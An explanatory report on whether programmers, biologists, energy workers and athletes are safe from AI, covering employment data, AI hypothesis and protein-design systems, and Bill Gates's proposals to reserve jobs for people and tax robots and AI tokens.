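The need for people to review AI-written code protects programmers for now, but it also delays the benefit they might get from cheaper software. If companies barely produce more, prices are unlikely to fall, and a dentist still can't afford a booking system. This protection may not last, because AI can review code too. Once companies trust it to do so, they could produce much more software with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer people.

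### Jobs, pay and vacancies

US statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, from software developers, who also design the software. The distinction matters because the two occupations have very different prospects, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2024 | about 121,000 | about 1.7 million |
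| Median annual pay, May 2024 | $98,670 | $133,080 |
| Official forecast, 2024–2034 | down 6% | up 16% |

In March 2025 The Washington Post reported that the number of computer programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had barely changed. A headline about "programmers" could therefore be true of computer programmers but false of developers, a group fourteen times as large.

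AI can't explain most of the long decline in the number of programmers. The US had about 530,000 in 2000, and the number had fallen a long way before ChatGPT existed. Some of the work went abroad, and employers increasingly wanted people who could design software as well as write it. The decline is still a bad sign for anyone whose job is turning another person's design into code, because that is what AI agents do best.

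The official counts for 2024 predate the agents that impressed Gates. Chen and Stratton, whose data run into 2026, found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in firms' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent in the number of engineers, so a typical firm with 100 engineers might have lost 13 without the study detecting it. The comparison would also miss a change that affected all firms at once, for example if companies without agents stopped hiring because they expected to buy agents soon.

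Vacancies have fallen much further than employment. Software development postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than double their February 2020 level, but by mid-2025 they were about a third below that level. They then recovered a little. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, but they were still well below their pre-pandemic level.

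### Why did hiring fall?

Software job postings were already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so something else must have started the decline. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, from near zero to more than 5 per cent by mid-2023. Higher rates hurt software because companies pay for it now and earn from it later. If a company discounts future income at 2 per cent a year, a product that will bring in $1 million in five years is worth about $906,000 today. At 7 per cent it is worth about $713,000, and the company may decide not to build it.

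Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Meta, which owns Facebook, had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 by September 2022. It laid off 11,000 that November, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that he had wrongly expected the pandemic boom in online activity to last. A tax change made things worse by requiring American firms, from 2022, to spread the deduction for software development over at least five years instead of taking it at once. Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025.

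These causes explain the timing of the first fall better than AI does. They explain less convincingly why vacancies stayed so low after interest rates began to fall in late 2024, and AI may well be part of the reason. Payroll studies also suggest that AI played a part, because they show losses concentrated among the youngest developers. But that pattern isn't conclusive, since a hiring freeze hurts beginners first whatever its cause.

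### Fewer computing students

Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell by 18 per cent and graduate enrolment by 27 per cent. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a shortage of students can't explain the decline.

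The figures are good evidence that young people have become more pessimistic about computing careers, but poor evidence about the careers themselves, because students respond to the same headlines and bad job market as everyone else. Visa rules may also help explain the fall among graduate students, since many come from abroad and the rules affect whether they can study in the United States and work there afterwards.

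Students have misjudged the demand for programmers before. After the dot-com crash, many avoided computing, and the number of American bachelor's degrees in the subject fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009. Those who studied it anyway graduated into a decade in which software companies struggled to hire enough people. The comparison isn't fully reassuring, since no machine in 2009 could do a junior programmer's work. But a student who starts in 2026 will graduate in about 2030 with fewer competitors, which will help if programming jobs are still available.

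### Safe in which sense?

Programming as an occupation is safe for at least the next few years. DeepMind has some of the best AI in the world, and its people still guide or contribute to nearly nine in ten code changes. Even if that share fell to one in ten, somebody would still have to do the remaining work.

The number of jobs is much less certain. Software developers have kept their jobs so far, while the smaller group of computer programmers has been shrinking for a quarter of a century. Over the next ten years, the total seems more likely to fall than to rise by the 16 per cent officially forecast for developers. AI's unaided success rate on tasks of a few hours doubled in seven months, and demand for software would have to grow very quickly to keep up. The main reason to doubt that jobs will fall is that companies have not yet turned extra code into much extra software.

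Pay is not safe for programmers who only turn specifications into code. It looks fairly safe for those who can design a system and find the faults in an AI agent's work. If AI takes over the easier tasks first, their pay could rise while their numbers fall, as happened to bookkeepers.

Beginners are the least safe. Companies used to give them the small, well-defined tasks that agents now handle, and beginners learned to judge other people's code by doing those tasks. Employers who need reviewers will prefer people who already have that experience. Companies will eventually have to train replacements for senior developers who retire, but no single company has much reason to pay for the training when a competitor can hire the person afterwards.

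## Are biologists and energy workers safe from AI?

Most biologists will probably still have work in a few years, but AI can already form new hypotheses, which press reports said it couldn't do. Research budgets currently affect biologists' jobs more than AI does. In energy, the safest workers are electricians and people who repair power lines, though few readers would think of them as the "energy experts" on the reported list.

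### Can AI form a new hypothesis?

A biologist's work has four main parts: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. A biologist who studies blindness might ask why certain cells in the eye stop clearing away waste, and suspect that a particular drug would restart them. They would then grow cells with and without the drug and judge whether any difference was real. On LADbible, Nair's case for biologists rested on forming hypotheses.

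FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, gave almost exactly this problem to an AI system called Robin. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how the system started with only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. It reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and chose to look for drugs that help cells in the retina engulf more waste. After reviewing about 400 papers on that subject, it proposed 30 candidates. The researchers tested five of them, then ten more from a new list that Robin produced after analysing the data. The best was ripasudil, a drug approved in Japan for glaucoma.

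People did all the laboratory work. They also replaced the material that Robin wanted to feed to the cells with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They had good reason to check Robin's analysis, in which ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, compared with 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both results favour the drug, but a company deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial would want to know which is right.

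Robin's idea was new but not a great leap, because its search had turned up one paper in which a similar drug had this effect on cells from human donors. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse's team acknowledged that it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to an AI system's famously original move in the board game Go. But many human hypotheses also come from combining published findings, so Robin's reliance on them does little to show that biologists' jobs are safe. FutureHouse released the work in May 2025, the same month that The Express Tribune quoted Gates calling the forming of hypotheses "deeply human".

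A year later, Google published stronger evidence. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes a system whose AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Microbiologists had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published it. When they put the question to Co-Scientist, it suggested that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses to reach new hosts, which matched their experiments. However, they had helped it considerably by asking a question they knew was worth asking.

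In another test, experts picked five leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of them killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Experts also ranked its answers to 11 research problems against those of three ordinary AI models. With 1 as the best rank, it averaged 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) is an outside check on a third system, Kosmos. It tested three of the system's hypotheses in radiation biology against what chance alone would produce. One held up well, one was uncertain and one failed. That is a respectable result for new hypotheses, but language models write as convincingly about bad ideas as about good ones, so somebody has to test them.

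According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI systems Robin and Co-Scientist were designed to assist researchers, not to replace them. Employers may still use them differently than their makers intended.

### Designing proteins

Newer models can also design molecules. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins using reasoning and code. In the main test, the models designed very small proteins to bind to a chosen target in the body, as many medicines do. A partner laboratory made 322 designs against five targets, and 35 (about 11 per cent) bound, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026).

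Results varied widely around the average, since 18 of the 35 hits were against one target and only one was against another. In the first campaign, the model drew the proteins' shapes, but a specialised program wrote the amino-acid sequences and others picked out the designs worth making. OpenAI published no data on whether the proteins are potent or toxic, so none of them is close to being a medicine.

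Anthropic handed more of the job to AI. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns of 24 to 48 hours against 16 targets. Two Claude models researched each target, chose where on its surface the designs should attach, ran open-source design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs. Two contract laboratories then made and tested them. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Against the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27 per cent. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical for such campaigns. Against the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition.

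It would be unfair to conclude that Claude is more than twice as good as GPT-6 at this, because the targets differed and Claude used specialised programs to draw the shapes, while GPT-6 drew them itself.

People chose Claude's targets, paid for the computing, ordered the proteins and interpreted the binding data. They also contributed a lot of expertise at the start by writing a prompt of about 16,000 words that explained how an expert runs such a campaign. But they had to write the prompt only once, and Anthropic has released it for anybody to use, which is bad for people who sell that expertise.

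Better designs also mean less laboratory work for each success. If each design has the same independent chance p of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one binder, a laboratory has to test 26 designs at a hit rate of 11 per cent, but only 10 at 27 per cent. It could employ fewer technicians or pursue more targets with the same staff. In practice, designs against the same target tend to succeed or fail together. The laboratories couldn't confirm binding for any of Claude's 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to.

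### Who runs the experiments?

An AI system can read 400 papers in an afternoon, but experiments still have to wait for cells to grow. Anthropic says that testing designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, and that a protein that binds is only the first step towards a drug. A study of ageing in mice takes two or three years, however quickly AI plans it.

Robots already do some of the physical work. Adaptyv, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, describes its laboratory as automated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of such laboratories, covers BacterAI, a system that chose culture conditions, used robots to measure how well bacteria grew, and worked out rules for what the bacteria need. In one project, the conditions were mixtures of the 20 common amino acids, which can be combined in more than a million ways. A machine that picks the most informative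 mixtures saves a huge amount of work. But people had chosen the bacteria, the ingredients and what to measure, so BacterAI couldn't discover that the bacteria needed an ingredient people had left out.

Inventing a new kind of experiment is harder for AI. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), current systems generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data, whereas a new kind of experiment may need a new measurement or new equipment. Biologists who develop methods are therefore better protected than technicians who fill plates with standard liquids. Biologists who work where laboratory robots are useless, such as an ecologist netting bats in a cave, are also better protected.

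Interpreting routine results offers less protection from AI. Anthropic gave a Claude model the raw files from two chemical tests on one sample, and it returned finished results in 23 and 19 minutes. It calculated the sample's purity as 96.4 per cent, against the laboratory's 96.33. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample. However, the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum in one of the tests, so the model may save less time than that comparison suggests.

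People chose the question or the target in all the studies of hypotheses and proteins, but this is little evidence of what AI can do, because the researchers set the studies up that way. A better reason to expect people to keep this task is that whoever pays for research wants a say in its purpose. A charity for children with leukaemia won't let an AI system switch its research to potato blight. But few people set research priorities, so this doesn't protect the many who carry them out.

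### Jobs and research money

The official American forecasts for biologists are fairly good. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of medical scientists, about 165,000 in 2024, to grow by 9 per cent by 2034. It expects growth of about 6 per cent for biochemists and biophysicists, and about 2 per cent for zoologists and wildlife biologists. Nobody seems to have isolated AI's effect on these jobs.

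The effect of funding is much easier to see. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, spends roughly $48 billion a year. In 2025 it cancelled about 2,000 grants, some of which it later restored. The White House also proposed cutting the agency's budget by about 40 per cent, but Congress declined. UMass Chan Medical School withdrew offers to PhD applicants because it couldn't be sure of federal money, not because of AI.

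The NIH can end up starting fewer projects even when its budget holds steady. In 2025 the government told it to pay more of its grants in full up front instead of year by year. A five-year grant worth $500,000 a year then takes $2.5 million from the first year's budget, so the same money pays for only a fifth as many new projects. In later years those grants need no further payments, which frees money for new ones, but that doesn't help a laboratory that has closed in the meantime.

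AI could also reduce employment without replacing anybody, by increasing how much each person spends on materials. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million a year and spends $600,000 on six people and $400,000 on materials. AI then lets each person plan twice as many experiments, so each uses about $133,000 worth of materials instead of $67,000. The laboratory can now afford only slightly more than four people. It runs about 40 per cent more experiments than before, but would need $1.4 million a year to keep all six people. Funders might provide the extra money if the research became that much more productive.

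Biology will survive as an occupation, since even the most automated projects needed people to choose targets and interpret the results. The number of jobs could rise or fall, and over the next five years it probably depends more on budgets than on AI. Pay looks fairly safe for biologists who can tell which of an AI system's 30 hypotheses are worth testing in a laboratory. Beginners are in a weaker position because they do much of the reading and routine analysis that AI does well, and they are the first to lose out when a grant doesn't arrive.

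### AI in energy work

"Energy expert" could describe several occupations, and AI affects them very differently. The term could cover an engineer who designs substations, an operator who balances the grid from a control room, or a trader who buys electricity for the next day. Read loosely, it could also include electricians and line workers.

AI is most useful for forecasting. Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, so they need to know hours ahead how much wind and sunshine to expect. In 2019, Google's DeepMind reported that predicting the output of wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by about 20 per cent, because the farms could promise deliveries in advance. Traders use similar forecasts, and algorithms already do much of the buying and selling in Europe's short-term power markets. Traders who react to small price changes all day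 are among the more exposed workers in energy, more so than those who negotiate long contracts, such as a fifteen-year deal with an aluminium smelter.

Engineers do a lot of work that AI could speed up, such as studying whether the grid can handle a new power station. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced a project with Google in 2025 to use AI to process applications for grid connections. This probably won't put many engineers out of work soon, because the backlog is large. At the end of 2024, the American projects waiting for a connection had more capacity than all the country's existing power stations. Faster studies would let more projects go ahead, and engineers would then have to design and supervise them.

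The press argued that energy experts are safe because a crisis requires human decisions, but that is only half right. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, the final stage took less than a minute, too little time for anyone to work out what was happening. People mattered more beforehand, when they decided how to run the grid that day, and afterwards, when they spent about sixteen hours restoring power step by step. Even so, American officials expect the number of power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers to fall by roughly a tenth over a decade.

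Meter readers had none of these protections. Smart meters send readings automatically, and even without AI, the number of American meter readers has fallen by more than half since the early 2000s.

### The shortage of electricians

The International Energy Agency counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024, up 2.2 per cent from the year before. Energy employment grew nearly twice as fast as employment in the wider economy, according to the agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025). The count covers far more than experts, since it includes coal miners and people who build cars.

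Electricians, pipefitters, line workers, plant operators and nuclear engineers are in especially short supply, Zawya reported. Technical jobs like these have grown by 2.5 million since 2019 and now make up over half of the energy workforce. In the agency's survey, 60 per cent of companies reported labour shortages, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. The ages of energy workers support these reports, although companies sometimes claim a shortage when they just don't want to pay more. In advanced economies, 2.4 energy workers are close to retirement for every one under 25.

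Some energy jobs are disappearing, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Employment in coal supply has fallen by 20 per cent in advanced economies since 2019, and several large oil companies announced job cuts in 2025 as prices fell. BusinessDay reported that the IEA expected overall growth in energy jobs to slow to about 1.3 per cent that year.

### What data centres add

AI is creating work for electricians because data centres need so much power. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The IEA projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses in a year, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is growth of nearly 16 per cent a year, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters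 of the increase. Companies may not manage to build all the projected capacity, partly because grid connections are slow and power equipment is scarce.

Most of the jobs come from building data centres. A large one may need well over a thousand workers during construction and only a hundred or so afterwards. The number of electricians needed therefore depends on how much capacity companies add each year, not on the total electricity data centres use. If data centres add 100 terawatt-hours of demand every year until 2030 and 50 a year after that, their consumption keeps rising, but about half of the builders have to find other work.

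An apprentice who starts in 2027 could qualify just as this boom slows down, but there should still be plenty of work. *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, lists ageing infrastructure and extreme weather among the growing risks to power grids. Workers will have to replace old cables and put lines back up after storms even if companies stop building data centres.

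### Could robots do the work on site?

Robots are the main long-term threat to electricians and line workers. They work best where they can repeat the same movement on open ground, so a solar farm is close to ideal. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts solar panels into place, and said it could install them in half the usual time. Robots are arriving in solar power, which has led the growth in electricity jobs since 2019, according to RiEnergia.

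Drones already inspect power lines, and China's State Grid uses robots for some repairs on live cables. Rewiring an occupied sixty-year-old hospital, where the cables don't match the drawings, is much harder to automate. So is repairing storm damage, which is different at every pole. For some years, robots seem more likely to take over particular tasks, especially dangerous ones, than to replace whole crews.

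| | Occupation survives | Number of jobs holds up | Pay holds up | Newcomers can get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | Probably, while the backlog lasts | Probably | Probably |
| Grid operators | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Few openings |
| Traders | Yes | Probably not | Only for some | With difficulty |
| Electricians and line workers | Yes | Yes, into the early 2030s | Probably | Yes |

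Electricians and line workers are the only group here in which beginners aren't at much of a disadvantage. Apprentices earn a wage while they learn, and employers have to train them because so many older workers are about to retire. The pay is also decent. In May 2024 the median American electrician earned about $62,000 a year and the median line worker about $93,000. Competition from people who can't find office jobs may threaten those wages before robots do, although apprenticeships of four or five years limit how quickly new workers can enter these trades.

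## Are athletes safe, and can people choose to keep other jobs?

Professional athletes are the safest of the four groups on the reported list, because spectators pay to watch people compete, and a machine that performs better can't replace that. But few people earn a living from sport, and officials and other staff are much less protected than the players. Gates now wants governments to reserve some other jobs for people by law. That could work for care and teaching, at a cost, but would be much harder for work that a country can import.

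### Chess after the computers won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Today a free program on a phone would beat any grandmaster. People still play chess and watch each other play. The website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025, and the human world championship draws a far larger audience than tournaments between computers.

The boom owed a lot to pandemic lockdowns and a hit television series, so it isn't evidence that computers are good for chess. They probably helped a little, since broadcasts now show a computer's running estimate of who is winning, which lets beginners follow games that would once have baffled them. Still, computers have been better than people at chess for nearly thirty years, and human players have kept their audience. But most of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters can't live on prize money, so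 they teach, write or stream, and computers now compete with them as teachers.

Contests between robots haven't hurt human sport either. In August 2025 Beijing hosted the World Humanoid Robot Games, where 280 teams from 16 countries entered robots in events such as football, running and boxing. The robots often fell over, which was part of the appeal. Better robots may draw bigger crowds, but people still watch the 100 metres even though cars have been faster than sprinters for well over a century. Athletes have more to fear from losing viewers to other entertainment. If teenagers watch AI-made videos instead of baseball, players lose income even though no machine has replaced them.

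### Line judges and umpires

Tennis fans want to watch people play, but most of them only want the line calls to be right. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its roughly 300 line judges with cameras and software, and kept about 80 of them as assistants to the chair umpires. During one match that year, an operator mistakenly switched off part of the system, which then missed a ball that was clearly out. Wimbledon kept the system without bringing back the line judges, and removed the operators' ability to switch it off.

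Baseball, the sport Gates joked about, has automated less. A human umpire in the American major leagues still judges every pitch, but since the 2026 season each team has started the game with two chances to appeal to a computer, which can overrule the umpire. The league had tried full automation in the minor leagues, but team staff there preferred appeals, so the umpires have kept their jobs.

Fans care even less who does the work away from the field. The Associated Press has used software to write reports on minor-league baseball games since 2016, and few readers of such short reports know or care who wrote them. AI affects a club's ticket sellers and accountants in much the same way as those in other industries.

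### How many people live from sport?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 20,000 athletes and sports competitors, about one American job in 8,000. Major League Baseball has 30 teams with 26 active players each, or 780 places for most of the season. Fewer than 2 per cent of American college athletes go on to play professionally. The International Tennis Federation found that about 14,000 people played in professional tournaments in 2013, but only about 600 earned enough prize money to cover their costs.

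Greater demand for sport wouldn't create many more jobs for athletes. If people want twice as many haircuts, the country needs about twice as many hairdressers. If twice as many people watch a baseball final, the teams still need the same number of players, and the extra money mostly goes to existing players. Sport is safe from AI, but it can't employ many people who lose their jobs elsewhere.

### Keeping other jobs on purpose

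Athletes need no law to protect them from robots, because fans already want to watch people. In much other work, the people who value human contact don't decide whether a human does the job. A patient may badly want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor, but the hospital chooses who delivers it and has to keep to a budget. Competition adds to the pressure to automate. According to HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*, Gates argues that once one company automates and cuts its prices, its rivals will feel they must do the same.

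Gates's Human Reserved proposal would keep some jobs for people. He compares reserved work to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to because "the loss would be too great". The idea came partly from watching professional caregivers look after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. RCPmag reported that they could understand what his father needed even when he couldn't express it clearly. Gates thinks people should do this work even if a robot could learn to do it, and that a person should also tell somebody they have an incurable disease.

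This argument is stronger than the usual one about AI's errors, because the case for a human voice at a deathbed doesn't depend on how often AI makes mistakes.

Gates told Axios that some jobs could be reserved for people permanently, while others could be protected temporarily because the people in them, such as factory workers late in their careers, can't realistically start again. He also suggested phasing AI into some occupations over years or decades. He wouldn't ban AI completely in education and health care, so a teacher might keep the job and use AI to do it better.

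Temporary protection helps current workers but not the next generation. Suppose a factory's welders are all between 50 and 65, and the government bars robots from their work for fifteen years. They can all reach 65 without losing their jobs to robots. But a school-leaver would be foolish to train as a welder there, and the factory has little reason to take on trainees.

### Why 40 per cent is the ceiling

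Gates has tried to calculate how many jobs a country could preserve this way. "In a very extreme form", he told Axios, people might initially keep 40 per cent of jobs, "but that's as high as I can get". According to GeekWire, he worked on the problem with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and considered shorter working days and earlier retirement as ways to share the remaining work.

He struggled because 40 per cent of jobs is a lot to protect. The United States has about 12 million schoolteachers, nurses, childcare workers and home care aides, who together hold roughly 8 per cent of its jobs. Adding everyone in manufacturing, including managers, brings the total to about 16 per cent. To reach 40 per cent, a government would also have to protect many jobs that have no special need for human contact and that younger workers could leave.

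Even if 40 per cent of work were reserved for people and shared equally, with AI doing the rest, a 40-hour week would shrink to 16 hours, or two days. That is close to the two- or three-day week that Gates mentioned to Jimmy Fallon. But at today's hourly wages, someone who earns $50,000 a year would then earn $20,000, so Human Reserved depends on a way to make up the other $30,000.

### Does the tax system favour machines?

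Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the units of text that companies use to measure and charge for AI use. Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax* reprints his argument. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages, but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot from its taxable profits immediately. Gates says this "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He doesn't suggest a rate, but he wants the tax to slow the change a little and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

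Suppose a warehouse can either pay a worker $50,000 a year for five years or buy a $250,000 robot that does the same work for as long. American employers pay 7.65 per cent payroll tax on most wages, and companies pay 21 per cent federal tax on profits. The table leaves out interest, repairs and health insurance.

| Cost over five years | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or purchase price | $250,000 | $250,000 |
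| Employer's payroll tax | $19,125 | $0 |
| Reduction in tax on profits | −$56,516 | −$52,500 |
| Final cost | $212,609 | $197,500 |

The robot is about $15,000, or 7 per cent, cheaper, entirely because of payroll tax. Gates's point about deducting the robot is weaker than it sounds, because a company also deducts wages as it pays them. The quick deduction still saves the company money, since spreading it evenly over the five years would cost about $4,800 at 5 per cent interest.

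*Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a simpler version that Gates later described to Ezra Klein. The government would define a unit of labour and charge the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot did the work. In the example, this would add $19,125 to the robot's cost and close the gap. The tax would be much harder to apply to software. If a chatbot answers a million questions, many of which nobody would have paid a person to answer, it isn't clear how many units of labour it has done.

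### What economists make of a tax on automation

The best-known support for Gates's diagnosis comes from Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They estimated that US taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 per cent of the return to labour, but only about 10 per cent of the return to equipment and software in the 2010s, and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, the best rates would be about 18 per cent for labour and 27 per cent for capital, and moving to them would raise employment by 4 per cent.

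They found that those rates would make a separate tax on automation unnecessary, and they recommend one only if the government can't correct the underlying rates. On its own, an automation tax of about 10 per cent would raise employment by 1.14 per cent, or roughly 1.8 million American jobs.

The tax stops automation that barely saves money. If a clerk processes an invoice for $3 and software does it for $2.90, automation saves the firm ten cents and takes work from the clerk. A 10 per cent tax raises the software's cost to $3.19, so the clerk keeps the task. But if the software costs $1, the tax raises its cost to only $1.10, and the firm automates anyway.

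That is awkward for Gates, who expects AI to become far cheaper than people. The cheaper AI gets, the fewer jobs a modest tax will save. Such a tax could still raise a lot of money, but one high enough to stop companies from using AI would raise almost none, so Gates has to decide how much revenue to give up to save jobs.

Critics also dispute the diagnosis. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, said that a similar MIT report had compared the taxes on labour and machinery incorrectly, and warned that higher taxes on machinery would hold back wages. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, objected to the claim that supermarket self-checkout machines displace cashiers without making anybody more productive, saying that this leaves out whatever the cashiers do next. That objection is reasonable when there is other work, but Gates argues that there soon won't be enough.

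Newer research gives two further reasons for taxing AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones, and predicts that this could happen soon. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, describes Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that companies have too little reason to avoid dismissing workers. A company that dismisses 1,000 people saves all their wages, but other companies bear most of the loss when those people spend less. The review also covers South Korea's "robot tax", a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. According to one study, this could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

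### Robots or tokens?

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in GeekWire that he would sign Gates's robot tax tomorrow but would drop the token tax, because token use is a poor measure of jobs lost. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens all day, while a system that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few. The token tax could therefore fall hardest on education, which Gates specifically wants to spare.

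Falling prices are another problem for a tax on tokens. Etzioni cites figures showing that AI of a given quality cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024. A fixed tax of $2 per million tokens would have gone from a tenth of the price to about 29 times the price. A 10 per cent tax would have avoided this, but its revenue would have fallen from $2 per million tokens to less than a cent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that AI companies could redefine the token.

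Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a bill in August that would tax AI and spend the money on creating jobs. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, he said the government would tax either the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI, whichever gave the higher figure. The rate would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses. Economists object that it would be more efficient to let companies use as much AI as they like and then tax their profits. Casar replied that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI would bring in more as the problem grew.

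Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Etzioni. They accept a token tax on consumers, which would work like a sales tax, but reject a tax on owning robots because it would discourage useful investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which sells tokens.) They would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own production, so a company that replaced its call centre with AI would pay nothing extra. Their tax is sensible as a way to raise money, since it could replace some of the tax revenue lost from wages, but it would do little to keep people in work.

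Etzioni also thinks the token tax would be impossible to collect, since people can run AI on their own laptops or on servers abroad. He thinks it would make Chinese models look cheaper, too. Governments already charge sales taxes on some foreign digital services, so they could probably tax large foreign sellers. They would have much more trouble taxing a company that runs a free model on its own computers.

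### Huang's case for leaving companies alone

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the tax because he believes that companies use higher productivity to grow and hire, and that AI will create more jobs than it removes (Pringle, 2026, *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). He accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and says he is happy to pay tax in general.

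Huang has a lot to lose from a tax on AI, since Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on. He is right about companies whose customers buy much more when prices fall. But a company can also grow by taking customers from less productive rivals, which then lay off staff, so hiring at successful companies doesn't prove that total employment will rise. A tax like Casar's would be a fairly cheap way to settle the disagreement, because if Huang is right, job losses will stay small and so will the tax.

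When Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, critics worried that it would hurt growth. The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University said it would discourage investment and could reduce hiring where robots help workers, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). Gates replies that critics overlook the value of work itself, and that faster innovation will let society afford "a little inefficiency". His second point is persuasive if AI makes a country much richer, but less so if growth stays ordinary, because the inefficiency would then take up a larger share of the gain.

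### Who would do the reserved work?

Etzioni calls Human Reserved both Gates's best idea and his most privileged one. He would reserve work for people when human involvement is the point, but not merely because the workers have nowhere else to go, since protecting those jobs makes services more expensive. Even for care, he doubts there would be enough people. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government projects about 765,000 openings for them each year through 2034. Gates's father had excellent carers because somebody could pay them, and if the law reserved care for humans without increasing the number of carers, rich families would outbid the rest.

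The comparison with a nature reserve also fails here, because a forest mostly needs people to leave it alone, while a reserved job needs people willing to do it. Etzioni, who sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion, would let such companions cover the hours when no carer is available.

In a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, republished by the World Economic Forum, Gates said a robot tax could help displaced workers move into caring for the elderly, reducing class sizes and supporting children with special needs. Raising the pay of about four million aides from $34,900 to $50,000 would cost roughly $60 billion a year. That is expensive, but it would attract far more carers than banning robots would.

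### Who decides, and who checks?

Gates admits he hasn't worked out who would choose the reserved jobs, and says people will have to settle this in public. Existing rules suggest they wouldn't always choose the work with the most human meaning. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so it still has pump attendants. In 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, and later won a contract that limits automation at their ports. They won it through bargaining power, which childcare workers have much less of.

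Chess gives some idea of how hard it would be to stop cheating. Organisers ban computer help, scan players for hidden devices and compare their moves with a computer's, yet Chess.com still closes hundreds of accounts a day for cheating. Employers could cheat more easily. A clinic could keep one nurse to sign care plans that AI had written for 500 patients, and call the work human. A rule is easiest to enforce when the customer can see it being broken. A patient would notice if a robot delivered a diagnosis, but a pupil might never know that AI had marked an essay.

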